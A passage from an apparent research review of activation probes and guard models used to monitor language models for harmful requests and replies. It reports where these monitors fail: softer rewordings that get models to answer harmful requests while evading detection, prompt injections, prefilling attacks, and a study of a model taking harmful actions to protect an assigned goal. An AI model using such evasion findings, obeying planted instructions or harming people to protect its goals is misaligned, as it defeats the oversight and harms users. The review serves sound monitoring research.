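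The cake example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the refusal direction also promotes words like "No". In Zhao and colleagues' conference slides, the refusal direction produced "No" even for a request to make a bomb, where the right answer was "Certainly". The direction may simply push the model towards negative words. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer, and Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may work in this shallower way. Still, the two directions clearly have different effects, and the cosine between them in Llama 2 was only about 0.1.

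Zhao and colleagues then built a monitor, Latent Guard, that reads the last instruction token. At every layer it measures whether the prompt's state is closer in direction to the harmful average or to the harmless one, and then it averages over the layers:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{LG}}(x) = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\left[\cos(h_\ell,\mu^{+}_\ell)-\cos(h_\ell,\mu^{-}_\ell)\right]$$

Layer 0 is the embedding. Latent Guard flags the prompt if the average across layers is zero or more. Suppose that at one layer the state is (0, 2), the harmful average is (3, 4) and the harmless average is (4, 3). The state's cosine similarity is 0.8 with the harmful average and 0.6 with the harmless average, so this layer contributes 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2. If there were only two other layers, contributing −0.1 and +0.05, the average would be 0.05 and Latent Guard would flag the prompt.

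On prompts that use persuasion to get around a model's safety training, Latent Guard classified 75% correctly when used with the model Qwen2. Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to recognise unsafe text, classified 17.8% correctly. Latent Guard also kept working after Zhao and colleagues had retrained a model to accept harmful requests. If these results held generally, an operator could catch harmful requests even when the model would answer them.

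#### Learned weights

Latent Guard uses nothing but averages, whereas a probe learns from the examples which numbers to rely on. A small neural probe, or MLP probe, has a layer of neurons between the state and the score, so it can use combinations of numbers that a linear probe cannot. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, use a method between averages and probes, called linear discriminant analysis:

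$$v \propto S_W^{-1}(\mu^{+}-\mu^{-})$$

The matrix S<sub>W</sub> measures how much prompts with the same label differ. If harmless prompts vary greatly in length, for example, the method gives less weight to directions that mostly reflect length. Mohammad and Bayazıt compute a direction this way at each layer and classify a prompt by how its score changes across layers, including how steadily it rises and where it first becomes high.

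### High scores on familiar benchmarks

The published scores are often very good. The MLP probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, which read the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, reached F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three datasets called WildJailbreak, BeaverTails and AEGIS 2.0. F1 combines the hit rate with precision, the share of flagged cases that really are harmful:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{hit rate}}{\text{precision}+\text{hit rate}}$$

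On AEGIS 2.0, the probe had a precision of 0.858 and a recall of 0.814, which gives an F1 score of 0.835. WildGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.819 on the same dataset, so the probe did slightly better with only 12.6 million parameters.

The study used only the plain requests in WildJailbreak, so the 99% is little evidence of how well the probe detects jailbreaks. The test prompts also came from the same source as the training prompts. The labels in BeaverTails show whether an answer is harmful, so the 83% does not cleanly measure how well the probe recognises harmful requests.

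Mohammad and Bayazıt trained their monitor on one dataset and also tested it on others, which is a harder test. On the model OLMo2-7B, the monitor averaged an F1 of 89.3 over eight benchmarks and reached 98.4 on WildJailbreak, where the best guard model scored 96.9. It scored below the best guard model on ToxicChat (74.6 against 78.9) and on OpenAI's moderation dataset (73.1 against 81.5).

High scores on prompts like those in their training data do not help an operator choose between monitors. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) reports that every activation monitor tested had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on prompts from the same sources as its training data. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.96 to 0.98 on the same prompts.

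### A judgement of the request or a plan to refuse

Mishra and colleagues tested 38 readers on 15 open models of up to 32 billion parameters, from Meta, Alibaba, Google and the research institute AI2. A reader here is a way of computing a harm score, such as Latent Guard or a linear probe, together with a token position and a training set. They describe the score that a reader gives prompt x on model m as a mixture:

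$$s_m(x) = a_m J_m(x) + b_m P_m(x) + \varepsilon$$

J is a judgement of the request, based on features such as its topic and the act it asks for. P is the model's plan, meaning how inclined it is to refuse, and ε is whatever remains. A monitor that mostly measures P can do well in tests, because models refuse many harmful requests. But if someone finds a wording that gets the model to answer, the plan to refuse disappears and the monitor's score falls.

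For example, in one harmless prompt, the user asks for four synonyms for "happy" to "murder" in the opening of an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, and Latent Guard flagged it at the last instruction token but not at the last template token. Gemma-3-12B refused it, and Latent Guard flagged it only at the last template token. Both flags were false alarms, but the word "murder" seems to have triggered the one for Llama, and the model's decision to refuse seems to have triggered the one for Gemma.

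#### The disagreement test

Nobody can measure a and b directly, because the model forms its plan from the same features of the request. Mishra and colleagues instead looked at prompts on which two models, A and B, behaved differently. On those prompts, let π<sub>AB</sub> be the probability that A's score is higher for a randomly chosen prompt that A refused than for one that A answered, and let π<sub>BA</sub> be the same thing for B. The test statistic is

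$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

Suppose A alone refuses prompts p and q, B alone refuses r and s, and both models' scores rank the prompts p, r, q, s from most to least harmful. A's refused prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so π<sub>AB</sub> is 0.75. B's refused prompt scores higher in the remaining pair, so π<sub>BA</sub> is 0.25 and the statistic is 0. The statistic is always 0 when two models share a score, however good or bad that score is. If B's score instead put r and s at the top, π<sub>BA</sub> would be 1 and the statistic 0.75, because B's score would match B's own refusals.

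For Latent Guard, the median over 78 pairs of models was 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last template token. For comparison, Mishra and colleagues computed the probability that a reply would begin with a word typical of refusals, such as "Sorry". This measure comes directly from the model's decision, and it reached 0.45. So the instruction-token score measures almost the same thing in every model, while the template-token score partly reflects what the particular model is about to do. This supports Zhao and colleagues' central claim about the two positions.

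The harmful requests that look worst are also the ones that models in general refuse, so a score can predict refusal without detecting the model's plan. The word-counting classifier, which never sees the model, scored a refused harmful prompt higher than an answered one 62% of the time. Latent Guard's instruction-token score did so 71% of the time. When Mishra and colleagues compared only prompts that equally many other models had refused, Latent Guard's figure fell to 59% at the instruction token but stayed at 76% at the template token.

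The plan also appears only partway through the network. In the first 40% of the layers, the template-token state was as independent of the model's decision as the instruction-token state was, but after that it followed the decision more and more closely. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that if all the models shared part of their plan to refuse, the disagreement test would count that part as judgement.

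### Catching more harmful requests than the model refuses

A model's refusal already signals that a request may be harmful, and it needs no extra computation. Mishra and colleagues therefore asked whether the monitors catch more harmful requests than the model already refuses. They collected 2,248 requests whose wording is misleading about whether they are harmful. Of the 1,712 harmful requests, 662 had slang, misspellings or similar changes, 750 came with a persuasive justification and 300 were jailbreaks. Of the 536 harmless requests, 300 were innocent requests wrapped in the same jailbreaks, and 236 were ordinary instructions with one or two words changed to sound violent or criminal.

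A monitor can catch more harmful prompts by flagging more prompts overall, so the comparison has to hold the number of false alarms fixed. For each model, Mishra and colleagues set every monitor's cut-off so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused, then counted the harmful prompts above the cut-off. The median model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts, or about 24 of them.

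| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, last instruction token | 0.62 | 22.5% |
| Latent Guard, last template token | 0.78 | 43.9% |
| Linear probe, last instruction token | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| MLP probe, last instruction token | 0.81 | 36.0% |
| Word counts | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence embedding, linear classifier | 0.79 | 32.7% |
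| Sentence embedding, MLP classifier | 0.81 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 39.5% |

The figures are medians over the 15 models. Latent Guard used its original 200 training prompts, while the probes and text classifiers used 2,000 from each class. The word-count classifier (TF-IDF) gives extra weight to words and word pairs that are rare in the collection. A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a separate, much smaller network computes from the whole text.

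At the last instruction token, Latent Guard flagged fewer harmful prompts than the model refused, and it ranked prompts less accurately than word counts did in all 15 models. More training data hardly helped it, because it relies on averages, which change little once they include a hundred prompts. The linear probe became much more accurate with more data. Its weights pointed almost exactly along the difference between the class averages when it was trained on 100 examples of each class (a cosine of 0.975), but the cosine fell to 0.32 with 2,000. The probe was still only as accurate as the sentence embeddings, which contain nothing from the model under test. These comparisons cannot show whether the model uses the information the probes detect. Testing that requires experiments that alter the model's computation.

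#### Where the template token's gain comes from

At the last template token Latent Guard does beat refusal. The gain has two parts, since the monitor misses some prompts that the model refused and catches some that it answered:

$$\text{gain} = -\hat\pi\,(1-h_{\mathrm{ref}}) + (1-\hat\pi)\,h_{\mathrm{ans}}$$

Here π̂ is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses (median 0.32), h<sub>ref</sub> is the monitor's hit rate on those prompts (median 0.94), and h<sub>ans</sub> is its hit rate on the harmful prompts that the model answers (median 0.18). Of all harmful prompts, the monitor misses about 2% that the model refuses (0.32 × 0.06) and catches about 12% that the model answers (0.68 × 0.18). This suggests a net gain of 10 percentage points over the model's own refusals.

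Mishra and colleagues report a median gain of 7.4 points, although Latent Guard's median of 43.9% is 11.8 points above the median refusal rate of 32.1%. Both figures are correct, and they differ because each median comes from a different model. The median refusal rate comes from Gemma-3-27B, the Latent Guard median from Gemma-3-4B, and the median gain from Qwen2.5-7B. The 7.4 points is the best summary of what a typical model gains. Latent Guard was clearly ahead of refusal in 12 models and clearly behind in none.

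Most of the gain seems to come from a better reading of the model's decision whether to refuse. Readers that Mishra and colleagues had built purely as refusal directions caught about as many harmful prompts (40% to 45%). A linear probe at this position got worse when trained on more harm labels. It beat refusal by 8.2 points with 100 examples of each class, but fell 2.5 points behind with 2,000. More labels should have helped if the useful signal there were a judgement of harm.

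The study counts a reply as a refusal only if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", so it counts a refusal in other words as an answer. A language model checked 135 replies to harmful prompts that the study had counted as answers, and labelled only 13 as harmful help. Most of the rest were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals without a stock phrase. For instance, when asked for statistics about unintelligent blondes, Qwen3-8B replied that no credible scientific evidence supported the claim. Latent Guard flagged that prompt, and the study credited it with doing better than the model's own refusal.

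Those 135 replies were a general sample, so replies to the requests Latent Guard flags could be more harmful. Mishra and colleagues read the openings of twelve replies to flagged requests, and three or four complied outright, including a fake news report of an imminent earthquake in Tokyo. To find out, someone would need to judge every reply in full. Either way, the 44% is the share of harmful requests caught, and many of those requests would not have led to a harmful reply.

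Across all 38 readers, those that beat refusal followed the model's own decision. No reader that was mostly independent of that decision clearly beat refusal on the full set. Reading at the template token gives an operator an early estimate, with little compute, of whether the model will refuse. This is narrower than a forecast of the full reply, and it fails where the model's own judgement fails. For example, Gemma-3-12B explained how people fabricate invoices after a user presented the request as fraud prevention. Neither Latent Guard, at either position, nor Llama Guard 3 flagged the request.

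#### Exceptions in the probes' favour

Activations had their clearest advantage on requests with a persuasive justification. On these, the linear probe at the last instruction token had an AUROC 0.11 higher than the sentence-embedding classifier trained on the same data, and it did better in all 15 models. Models refused only 4.7% of these requests, while some instruction-token readers caught up to 26%. Operators most want a second check on requests like these, but the probe needed 2,000 labelled examples of each class.

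Probes were also much better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones that sounded violent or criminal. When Mishra and colleagues set the cut-off using only those harmless prompts, the linear probe caught 47 percentage points more harmful prompts than refusal did, while the embedding classifier caught about 3 points more. But at that cut-off the probe also flagged 59% of the harmless requests written like jailbreaks, while the models refused 4% of them. One such request was a question to a "privileged AI" about Stephen Hawking's contributions to science.

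The choice of cut-off probably explains much of the conflict with the earlier results for Latent Guard. When Mishra and colleagues set cut-offs on ordinary prompts, their probe flagged 72% of the persuasive and 79% of the jailbreak prompts that the models had answered, which looks similar to the success Zhao and colleagues reported. But the same cut-offs also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded prompts. Llama Guard 3 flagged too few prompts at its standard cut-off. It still ranked persuasive requests well, but its scores for them dropped, so it flagged only 11% of those whose plain versions it had flagged. When compared at the same false-alarm rate, Llama Guard 3 beat the original Latent Guard on every model.

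The text of the requests contains enough information to identify most of the harmful ones. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability, was given each request with a written definition of harm and caught 67% of the harmful prompts at the same false-alarm rate. TypeSafe has not published Jev's size or training data, and each request requires an extra call, so Jev can't be compared fairly on price. Mishra and colleagues also did not test activation probes that combine many token positions.

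### Prompts unlike the training data

Reworded prompts are one case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a monitor was trained on and the data it meets in use. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested a larger shift by changing datasets. Probes trained to separate ordinary instructions from one collection of harmful prompts were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same sources. On two other harmful collections, the same probes recognised between 0% and 43% of the prompts as harmful, depending on the model and the training data. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on prompts from the original sources, so the probes could have succeeded there by learning to tell the two datasets apart.

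To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful words in the prompts but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. Paraphrasing the harmless prompts raised accuracy to between 83% and 100%. Some of the replacements were odd, though, and a probe may misclassify strange text just because it is strange. For example, the rewriting instructions gave "lauder clothes" as a substitute for "launder money".

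The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest, such as how to kill a Python process. Yet when Wang and colleagues asked the models whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time. Those prompts were fairly blatant, but the result suggests that the probes missed something the models could detect.

#### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

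Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested probes on pairs of requests that share a topic and a similar form but ask for different things. For example, one request might ask how to deploy malware and the other how to analyse it after an attack. For each of five models, Schwarz built a difference-of-averages score from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and chose a cut-off that caught about 95% of harmful requests. The AUROC was between 0.996 and 0.999 on ordinary test data, but fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on 70 such pairs.

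The false alarms were worse than these AUROCs suggest. The scores caught at least 94% of the harmful twins but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones, including 69 of 70 for Llama 3.1 8B. Other probes trained on the same prompts blocked at most 21% of the harmless twins, but they caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

On XSTest, by contrast, Schwarz's scores flagged at most 3 of the 250 harmless prompts, whereas the probes of Wang and colleagues had flagged 40% or more. A monitor can evidently do well on one test of alarming but harmless wording and badly on another. In most of the pairs, the harmful request scored higher than the harmless one. But some harmless requests scored higher than harmful requests from other pairs, so no single cut-off separated the two groups well.

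Text classifiers transferred even worse, with an AUROC of 0.535 to 0.567 on the twins, so this weakness is not specific to activations. The activations did contain the missing distinction, because probes that Schwarz trained on some of the pairs and tested on others reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995. Training on a larger set of about 3,000 reviewed requests, with no twins in it, also recovered much of the loss. A better version of the averaging method, trained on this set and with a cut-off chosen on separate data, caught 87% to 97% of the harmful twins and blocked 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. On other collections of pairs, it caught as few as 56% of the harmful twins.

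Researchers who use easy harmless prompts, such as recipes and sums, to choose which layer to probe may also choose one that is too early for real traffic. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026), probes separated harmful prompts from easy harmless ones best in the early to middle layers, and from difficult harmless ones best in much later layers.

#### Training on closer matches

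The same approach helps with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested monitors on clean versions of attacks, with the same tool output at the same point in the conversation but no injected instruction. A standard probe wrongly flagged 80% of these. The study's own classifier flagged 59% after ordinary training, and 17% when its training data included such clean versions.

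Instructing the model to classify the input can also improve a probe. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction of this kind after the user's request and read the activations at the end of it. The software then discards the instruction, so the reply does not change. They tested each probe on datasets missing from its training data. The instruction raised the AUROC by up to about 4 points. Most of the improvement was in Llama and Gemma, with little in Qwen, whose AUROC was already close to the maximum.

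Telling the model to sort inputs into "A" and "B" worked about as well as telling it to sort them into "malicious" and "benign". Asking for a classification seems to matter more than saying what the classes are, though naming the real classes did help at very low false-alarm rates. The improvement is small compared with the drop found in an earlier study by Fomin, cited by David and Fomin, in which leaving a dataset out of training lowered the AUROC of such classifiers by 8 to 16 points.

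#### The same request in softer words

Even a monitor that works on new datasets may fail on the harmful requests that the model would answer. Those matter most, because catching a request adds little if the model would have refused it anyway. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote blunt, direct and indirect versions of 647 harmful requests, and judges checked that the intent stayed the same. Given eight attempts at each request, Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions at least once and 340 of the indirect ones.

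Karne then set seven monitors to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. On the indirect versions, every monitor flagged a larger share of the requests that the model refused than of those it answered, with ratios from 1.1 to 6.4. A version of Latent Guard flagged 66% of the refused requests and 24% of the answered ones, and two probes did about the same. The separate guard models varied widely, and the best flagged 55% of the answered requests. The model's answers were usually harmful, unlike most of the "answers" in the study by Mishra and colleagues. Of the 344 requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly and answered when they were worded more softly, 297 got at least one answer that two automated graders both rated harmful.

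For those 344 requests, the softer wording also lowered the model's internal harm score at the last instruction token by 3.8 times the standard deviation of scores on ordinary prompts. This weakens the case that a model's activations will show the harm in a request even when the model is willing to answer it. Combining monitors hardly helped, because they tended to miss the same requests.

Karne improved one of the guard models by retraining it on all three wordings of each harmful request, together with harmless requests at similar levels of bluntness. Its hit rate on answered requests rose from 24% to 89%. That guard reads only text, but a probe could be trained on the same examples.

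## Forecasting the reply or action from early activations

To forecast harmful replies, researchers let the model finish its reply, label what it wrote, and train a classifier to predict that label from activations they recorded earlier. The labels depend on the model as well as the prompt, because one model may refuse a request that another answers.

### ForeSight

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSight*, built a forecaster this way. (They are not the Wang and Wei of *False Sense of Security*.) They took prompts from five safety benchmarks, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B answer them, and asked three larger language models whether each finished reply was harmful. They kept only the replies on which all three judges agreed. ForeSight had to predict the judges' verdict from the answering model's state just after it produced the first token of its reply.

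At each layer, the method trains a linear classifier with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. The classifier has one list of weights for "harmful" and another for "harmless", and the gap between them shows how much the j-th number in the state matters:

$$a_j = |W_{\text{harmful},j} - W_{\text{harmless},j}|$$

ForeSight selects the numbers with the largest gaps first, stopping when they account for 35% of the total gap. It then groups numbers that rise and fall together across the training prompts, replaces each group with its average, and passes the averages from all layers to a small neural network. On Mistral-7B, an additional test model, this reduced 131,072 numbers to 640 and raised F1 from 80.0 to 88.3, so most of the original numbers probably interfered with the prediction.

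ForeSight's F1 averaged 73.1 on Llama and 76.7 on Qwen, and it beat every rival in nine of the ten combinations of model and benchmark. These scores appear to use a version of F1 that averages the results for harmful and harmless replies. ForeSight's accuracy is less impressive. On the HarmEval benchmark, it classified 79% of Llama's replies correctly, while always predicting "harmless" would have been right about 63% of the time. On CatQA, it classified 65% of Llama's replies correctly, only slightly better than the roughly 63% from always predicting "harmful".

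The Qwen results depend on very few harmful replies. On HarmEval, the published scores are consistent with a test set of 94 replies, only one of them harmful. ForeSight detected that reply and wrongly flagged one harmless reply. Its F1 of 83.1, which is 26.5 points above the best rival's, depends on that single detection. On CatQA, the scores are consistent with ForeSight detecting one of three harmful replies in a test set of 103.

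When Wang and colleagues trained ForeSight on one benchmark and tested it on the other four, its average F1 was between 42 and 59 for Llama and between 59 and 72 for Qwen. Always predicting the same outcome scores below 50 on this version of F1, so some of the Llama forecasters had learned little that carried over to other benchmarks. The researchers also left out replies on which the judges disagreed, including about a third of Llama's replies on ToxicChat, which made the task easier.

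The comparison between ForeSight and text-based methods is hard to interpret. Several of the baselines were language models that could read the first ten tokens of the reply, but they were instructed to answer "harmless" if the opening was too short or ambiguous. None of the text classifiers was trained on the prompt and first token together, which would have been the closest match to the information ForeSight could use.

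Some of ForeSight's mistakes suggest that it was partly recognising harmful requests. It raised false alarms when a sensitive prompt got a safe or evasive reply, and it missed harmful replies that came with disclaimers or followed a role-playing prompt. It did worse on states from just before the first token, but Wang and colleagues had trained it on states from after that token and did not retrain it, so the result doesn't show how much a forecaster could learn from the earlier states.

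*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports much higher scores for a probe on the first few tokens of the reply, with AUROCs of 0.968 to 1.000 on seven models. Stopping the reply when the probe fired cut the success rate of prefilling attacks to zero on all seven. In these attacks, the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply, often something like "Sure, here is how". Because that opening already commits the model to answering, there is less left for the probe to predict than there was for ForeSight.

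### Decisions that form before the answer

Probes can forecast behavior even earlier if they are allowed to abstain when unsure. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes of this kind on the final token of the prompt. They set the cut-off at the lowest confidence above which a probe was right at least 90% of the time on a separate set of examples. For example, if a probe were at least 0.8 confident on 40 of 100 examples and right on 36 of those, 0.8 would meet the 90% requirement. With that cut-off, the probe would make a prediction only when its confidence was at least 0.8, and the model would run as usual on the remaining inputs.

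Ashok and May used probes on early activations to predict Llama-3.1-8B's answers on 27 text-classification datasets, which let them skip the explanation the model normally wrote first. This reduced computation by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points. The probes did worse when the model's output was longer, and they could not predict whether its answer would be correct.

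In a test of refusals, the model was told to refuse malicious prompts. The probe made confident predictions for 83% of the prompts from WildJailbreak, and over 90% of those predictions were right. This may be weak evidence that the probe can forecast behaviour, since a probe that recognised malicious prompts would also have predicted most of the refusals. On KnownUnknown, a set of questions that may have no answer, the probe made confident predictions for only about 15%.

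Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used a linear probe to predict whether two reasoning models would call a tool. Before the models had written any reasoning, the probe's AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks tested. It fell early in the reasoning, then rose to nearly perfect by the end. The probe's earliest prediction matched its final one over 80% of the time, so the models often leaned one way from the start, but that could still change.

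To test whether that leaning had any effect, Esakkiraja and colleagues added the difference between the average "tool" and "no tool" states to the model's activations. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control, the model normally explained that it could not play songs. With this direction added, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100. At the strongest setting, adding such a direction changed between 21% and 79% of decisions not to use a tool when the models reasoned first. A direction from an unrelated task changed none. The early signal therefore probably plays some part in the decision, though calling a volume control is very different from doing harm.

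Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, came closer to forecasting harm. They gave reasoning models only harmful prompts, so a probe could not succeed just by separating harmful requests from harmless ones. Additional training in reasoning had made these models less likely to refuse, and they answered some prompts and refused others. In one case, a model wrote in its reasoning that a task was illegal, then explained in its reply how to do it.

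Chan and colleagues cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence, had the model answer from that point, and labelled the answer safe or unsafe. They applied a linear probe to the last layer's state at the end of each sentence. When the probe predicted the answer the model would give after its full reasoning, its F1 on safe replies rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. They concluded that a reliable forecast needs about half the reasoning.

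The same probe, trained on 100 examples, also predicted the replies in 60 test cases better than seven computer-science graduate students who read the reasoning. Students who had seen those examples did worse than those who had not, apparently because they had picked up irrelevant cues such as length.

### The ceiling that random sampling sets

Some of the uncertainty in a forecast comes from the random sampling of the model's tokens. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) provide figures that show how much this can matter. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 252 conflicts, made from 14 goals and 18 harms, in which it could protect an assigned goal only by doing something harmful. In each, the model first chose harm or refusal in a one-token answer, then acted by calling one of two simulated tools.

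They also inserted the model's answer themselves. For each prompt, they made two otherwise identical transcripts, one with the token for the harmful choice and one with the token for refusal, and let the model act from there. It took the harmful action about 98.1% of the time after the harmful choice and about 3.4% of the time after the refusal.

Jaipersaud and Creager read the probabilities of the two answer tokens rather than the activations inside the model. But the model computes those probabilities directly from its final state, so they are part of what someone with full access to the activations could know. If d is the harmful token's score minus the refusal token's, and τ is the temperature (a setting that controls how random the draw is), the probability of the harmful choice is

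$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/\tau}}$$

and, using the two rates above, the probability of the harmful action is

$$P(\text{harmful action}) \approx 0.981\,w + 0.034\,(1-w)$$

Suppose an input gives w = 0.3. A forecaster who knows this exactly still has to say "harm" or "refusal" before the software draws the token. "Harm" will be right 30% of the time and "refusal" 70%. In general, the best possible accuracy is

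$$\max(w,\,1-w)$$

Reading more activations cannot raise this ceiling, because the activations don't contain the random number that determines the draw. For the action itself, the probability of harm is 0.981 × 0.3 + 0.034 × 0.7, or about 0.32, so the ceiling is about 68%.

Once the token is known, the forecaster can simply predict that the action will match it. This is right with probability

$$0.3 \times 0.981 + 0.7 \times 0.966 \approx 0.97$$

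Waiting until the model has generated the first token of its reply has raised the best accuracy from 68% to 97%. ForeSight may get some of its advantage from this wait, since the first token often shows whether the model is refusing.

The ceiling on forecasting accuracy is low only when the model could easily go either way. In the experiment, 62 of the 252 conflicts had harm probabilities near 0 and 135 had probabilities near 1. A forecaster that was right on 98% of those 197 and 75% of the other 55 would be right about 93% of the time overall. Lowering the temperature also raises the ceiling. At the study's temperature of 0.7, a harm probability of w = 0.3 corresponds to a score difference of about −0.59. At a temperature of 0.2, the same difference gives a harm probability of about 5%, and the ceiling rises to 95%.

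An accurate probability can be useful even when the outcome for a single input is hard to predict. If one input has a 30% chance of leading to harm and another has a 1% chance, an operator would want to stop the first, even though "refusal" is the better guess for both. A forecaster should also be scored on its probabilities, by checking whether about 30% of the inputs it rates at 30% lead to harm.

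### Why long tasks are harder to forecast

An agent that works for an hour will receive tool results, web pages and messages from other people that did not exist when it started. Activations from the start of the task can't contain that information. They may show how the agent is inclined to respond to a threatening email, for example, but not whether one will arrive.

Jaipersaud and Creager found that the model's choice in a given conflict depended on the setting and the form of the answer. Putting 94 of their conflicts into short fictional scenarios moved the model's preferences towards refusal but roughly preserved the order of the conflicts from most to least likely to end in harm. The model chose harm in 48% of its replies when it described its next action in a sentence, and in 74% when it had to call a tool.

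They then put the same conflicts into a simulated mailbox. When the relevant messages were already open and the prompt spelled out that only the harmful action would save the goal, the model took that action in 45% of runs. The rate fell to 25% when the model had to work this out itself, and to 3% when it also had to find the messages. In that last version, 84% of runs ended with neither the harmful action nor a refusal. A forecast based on the model's preference in the short prompt would have predicted far too much harm, because most runs never reached the choice.

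Taking a new reading after each message or tool result would help, and the later section on deployed monitors covers systems that keep reading activations as the model works. But even a new reading can be misleading about what the model will do next. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) tested this with prompt injections. In one case, the user asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the date of the next yoga class, and an instruction planted in the calendar told it to delete a file. The model complied with the planted instruction in 141 of 240 attacked runs.

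A probe trained to separate the unsafe runs from all others flagged all 141 unsafe runs before the model acted, but it also flagged all 99 attacked runs in which the model ignored the instruction. The probe had mostly learned to detect attacks. Among attacked runs, its AUROC for predicting whether the model would comply was only 0.67.

Sinha then trained probes only on attacked runs, so that recognising an attack no longer helped. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.85 using activations from up to two steps before the action. A text classifier did equally well, so activations had no clear advantage on this task. The model's own estimates of its chance of complying had an AUROC of 0.62. The model always chose its most likely token in these runs, so random sampling cannot explain the remaining errors.

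This may explain some earlier failures. Sinha describes a study by Fomin and colleagues in which a direction perfectly separated the examples used to build it but did not fire in any of 342 cases where the model went on to act unsafely. Sinha did not reanalyse their data to check this explanation. Sinha's own runs had three steps, and the probes predicted only the model's next action, so they are weak evidence about tasks that last an hour.

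### Running the model instead

One could also run the model instead of forecasting its behavior. Park (2022), in *The limited upside of interpretability*, argues that this will generally be the most efficient way to predict what a complex agent will do. The argument relies on computational irreducibility, an idea Park takes from a paper on predicting ecosystems. A system is computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its future state is to let it go through every step. By contrast, astronomers can predict where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every moment in between. Park thinks advanced AI agents interacting with their surroundings will plausibly be irreducible.

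For an ordinary chat reply, running the model is a strong alternative to using a probe. An operator could generate twenty replies to the same prompt and have a judge count the harmful ones. If the true probability of harm were 30%, the estimate would typically be off by about 10 percentage points, since √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20) ≈ 0.10. This method needs no access to activations and no training data for a probe, but generating twenty replies takes far more compute than running a probe, which takes almost none.

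Running an agent in advance is harder, because the operator would need a copy of the agent's surroundings, including people who have not yet written their emails. Erik, a commenter on Park's essay, shared Amodei's worry that a deceptive model would behave well in tests. To expose such a model by running it, an operator would have to give it a real chance to do harm or a fake one that it mistakes for real.

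Erik also argued that Park's reasoning allows for coarse predictions. Nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, without running it, but someone who roughly understands how it works can predict that it will win. Another commenter, Beth, pointed out that people predict one another quite well from goals and habits. Park agreed that such predictions are useful but remained concerned that researchers who infer an AI's intentions from its internal data rely on assumptions that may fail in a new environment.

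The experiments so far fit the idea that coarse predictions are easier than exact ones. A model may determine whether it will help long before it determines the exact words of its reply. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes to predict the exact token a model would produce several places later in ordinary text. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from word frequency, at any layer in any of the three models. But after 30 to 40 sentences of reasoning, the probes of Chan and colleagues could predict 50 sentences ahead whether a reply would be safe, with an F1 of about 50 to 60.

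Park's case rests on analogies with ecosystems and brains, and nobody has shown that language models are irreducible in the relevant sense. Another commenter objected that predictability comes in degrees, so it makes little sense to ask whether a system is reducible or not. This seems right as a criticism of the concept, but it doesn't resolve Park's doubt about new environments, which is reasonable given ForeSight's weak results on unfamiliar benchmarks.

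### Predicting from causal mechanisms

A forecast might carry over better to unfamiliar inputs if it used the parts of the computation that produce the behaviour. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, but they forecast whether answers would be correct, not whether they would be harmful. In one of their five tasks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had to say whether an item's price fell between two bounds. A model could solve this by checking the price against each bound and combining the results.

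Their best method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the model is still using its usual mechanism. Researchers first find the part of the state that carries an intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower bound. They then take that part from the run on a new prompt and put it into runs on familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. If the rows of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span this part of the state, the transplant is

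$$r' = (I - Q^{\top}Q)\,r_{\text{familiar}} + Q^{\top}Q\,r_{\text{new}}$$

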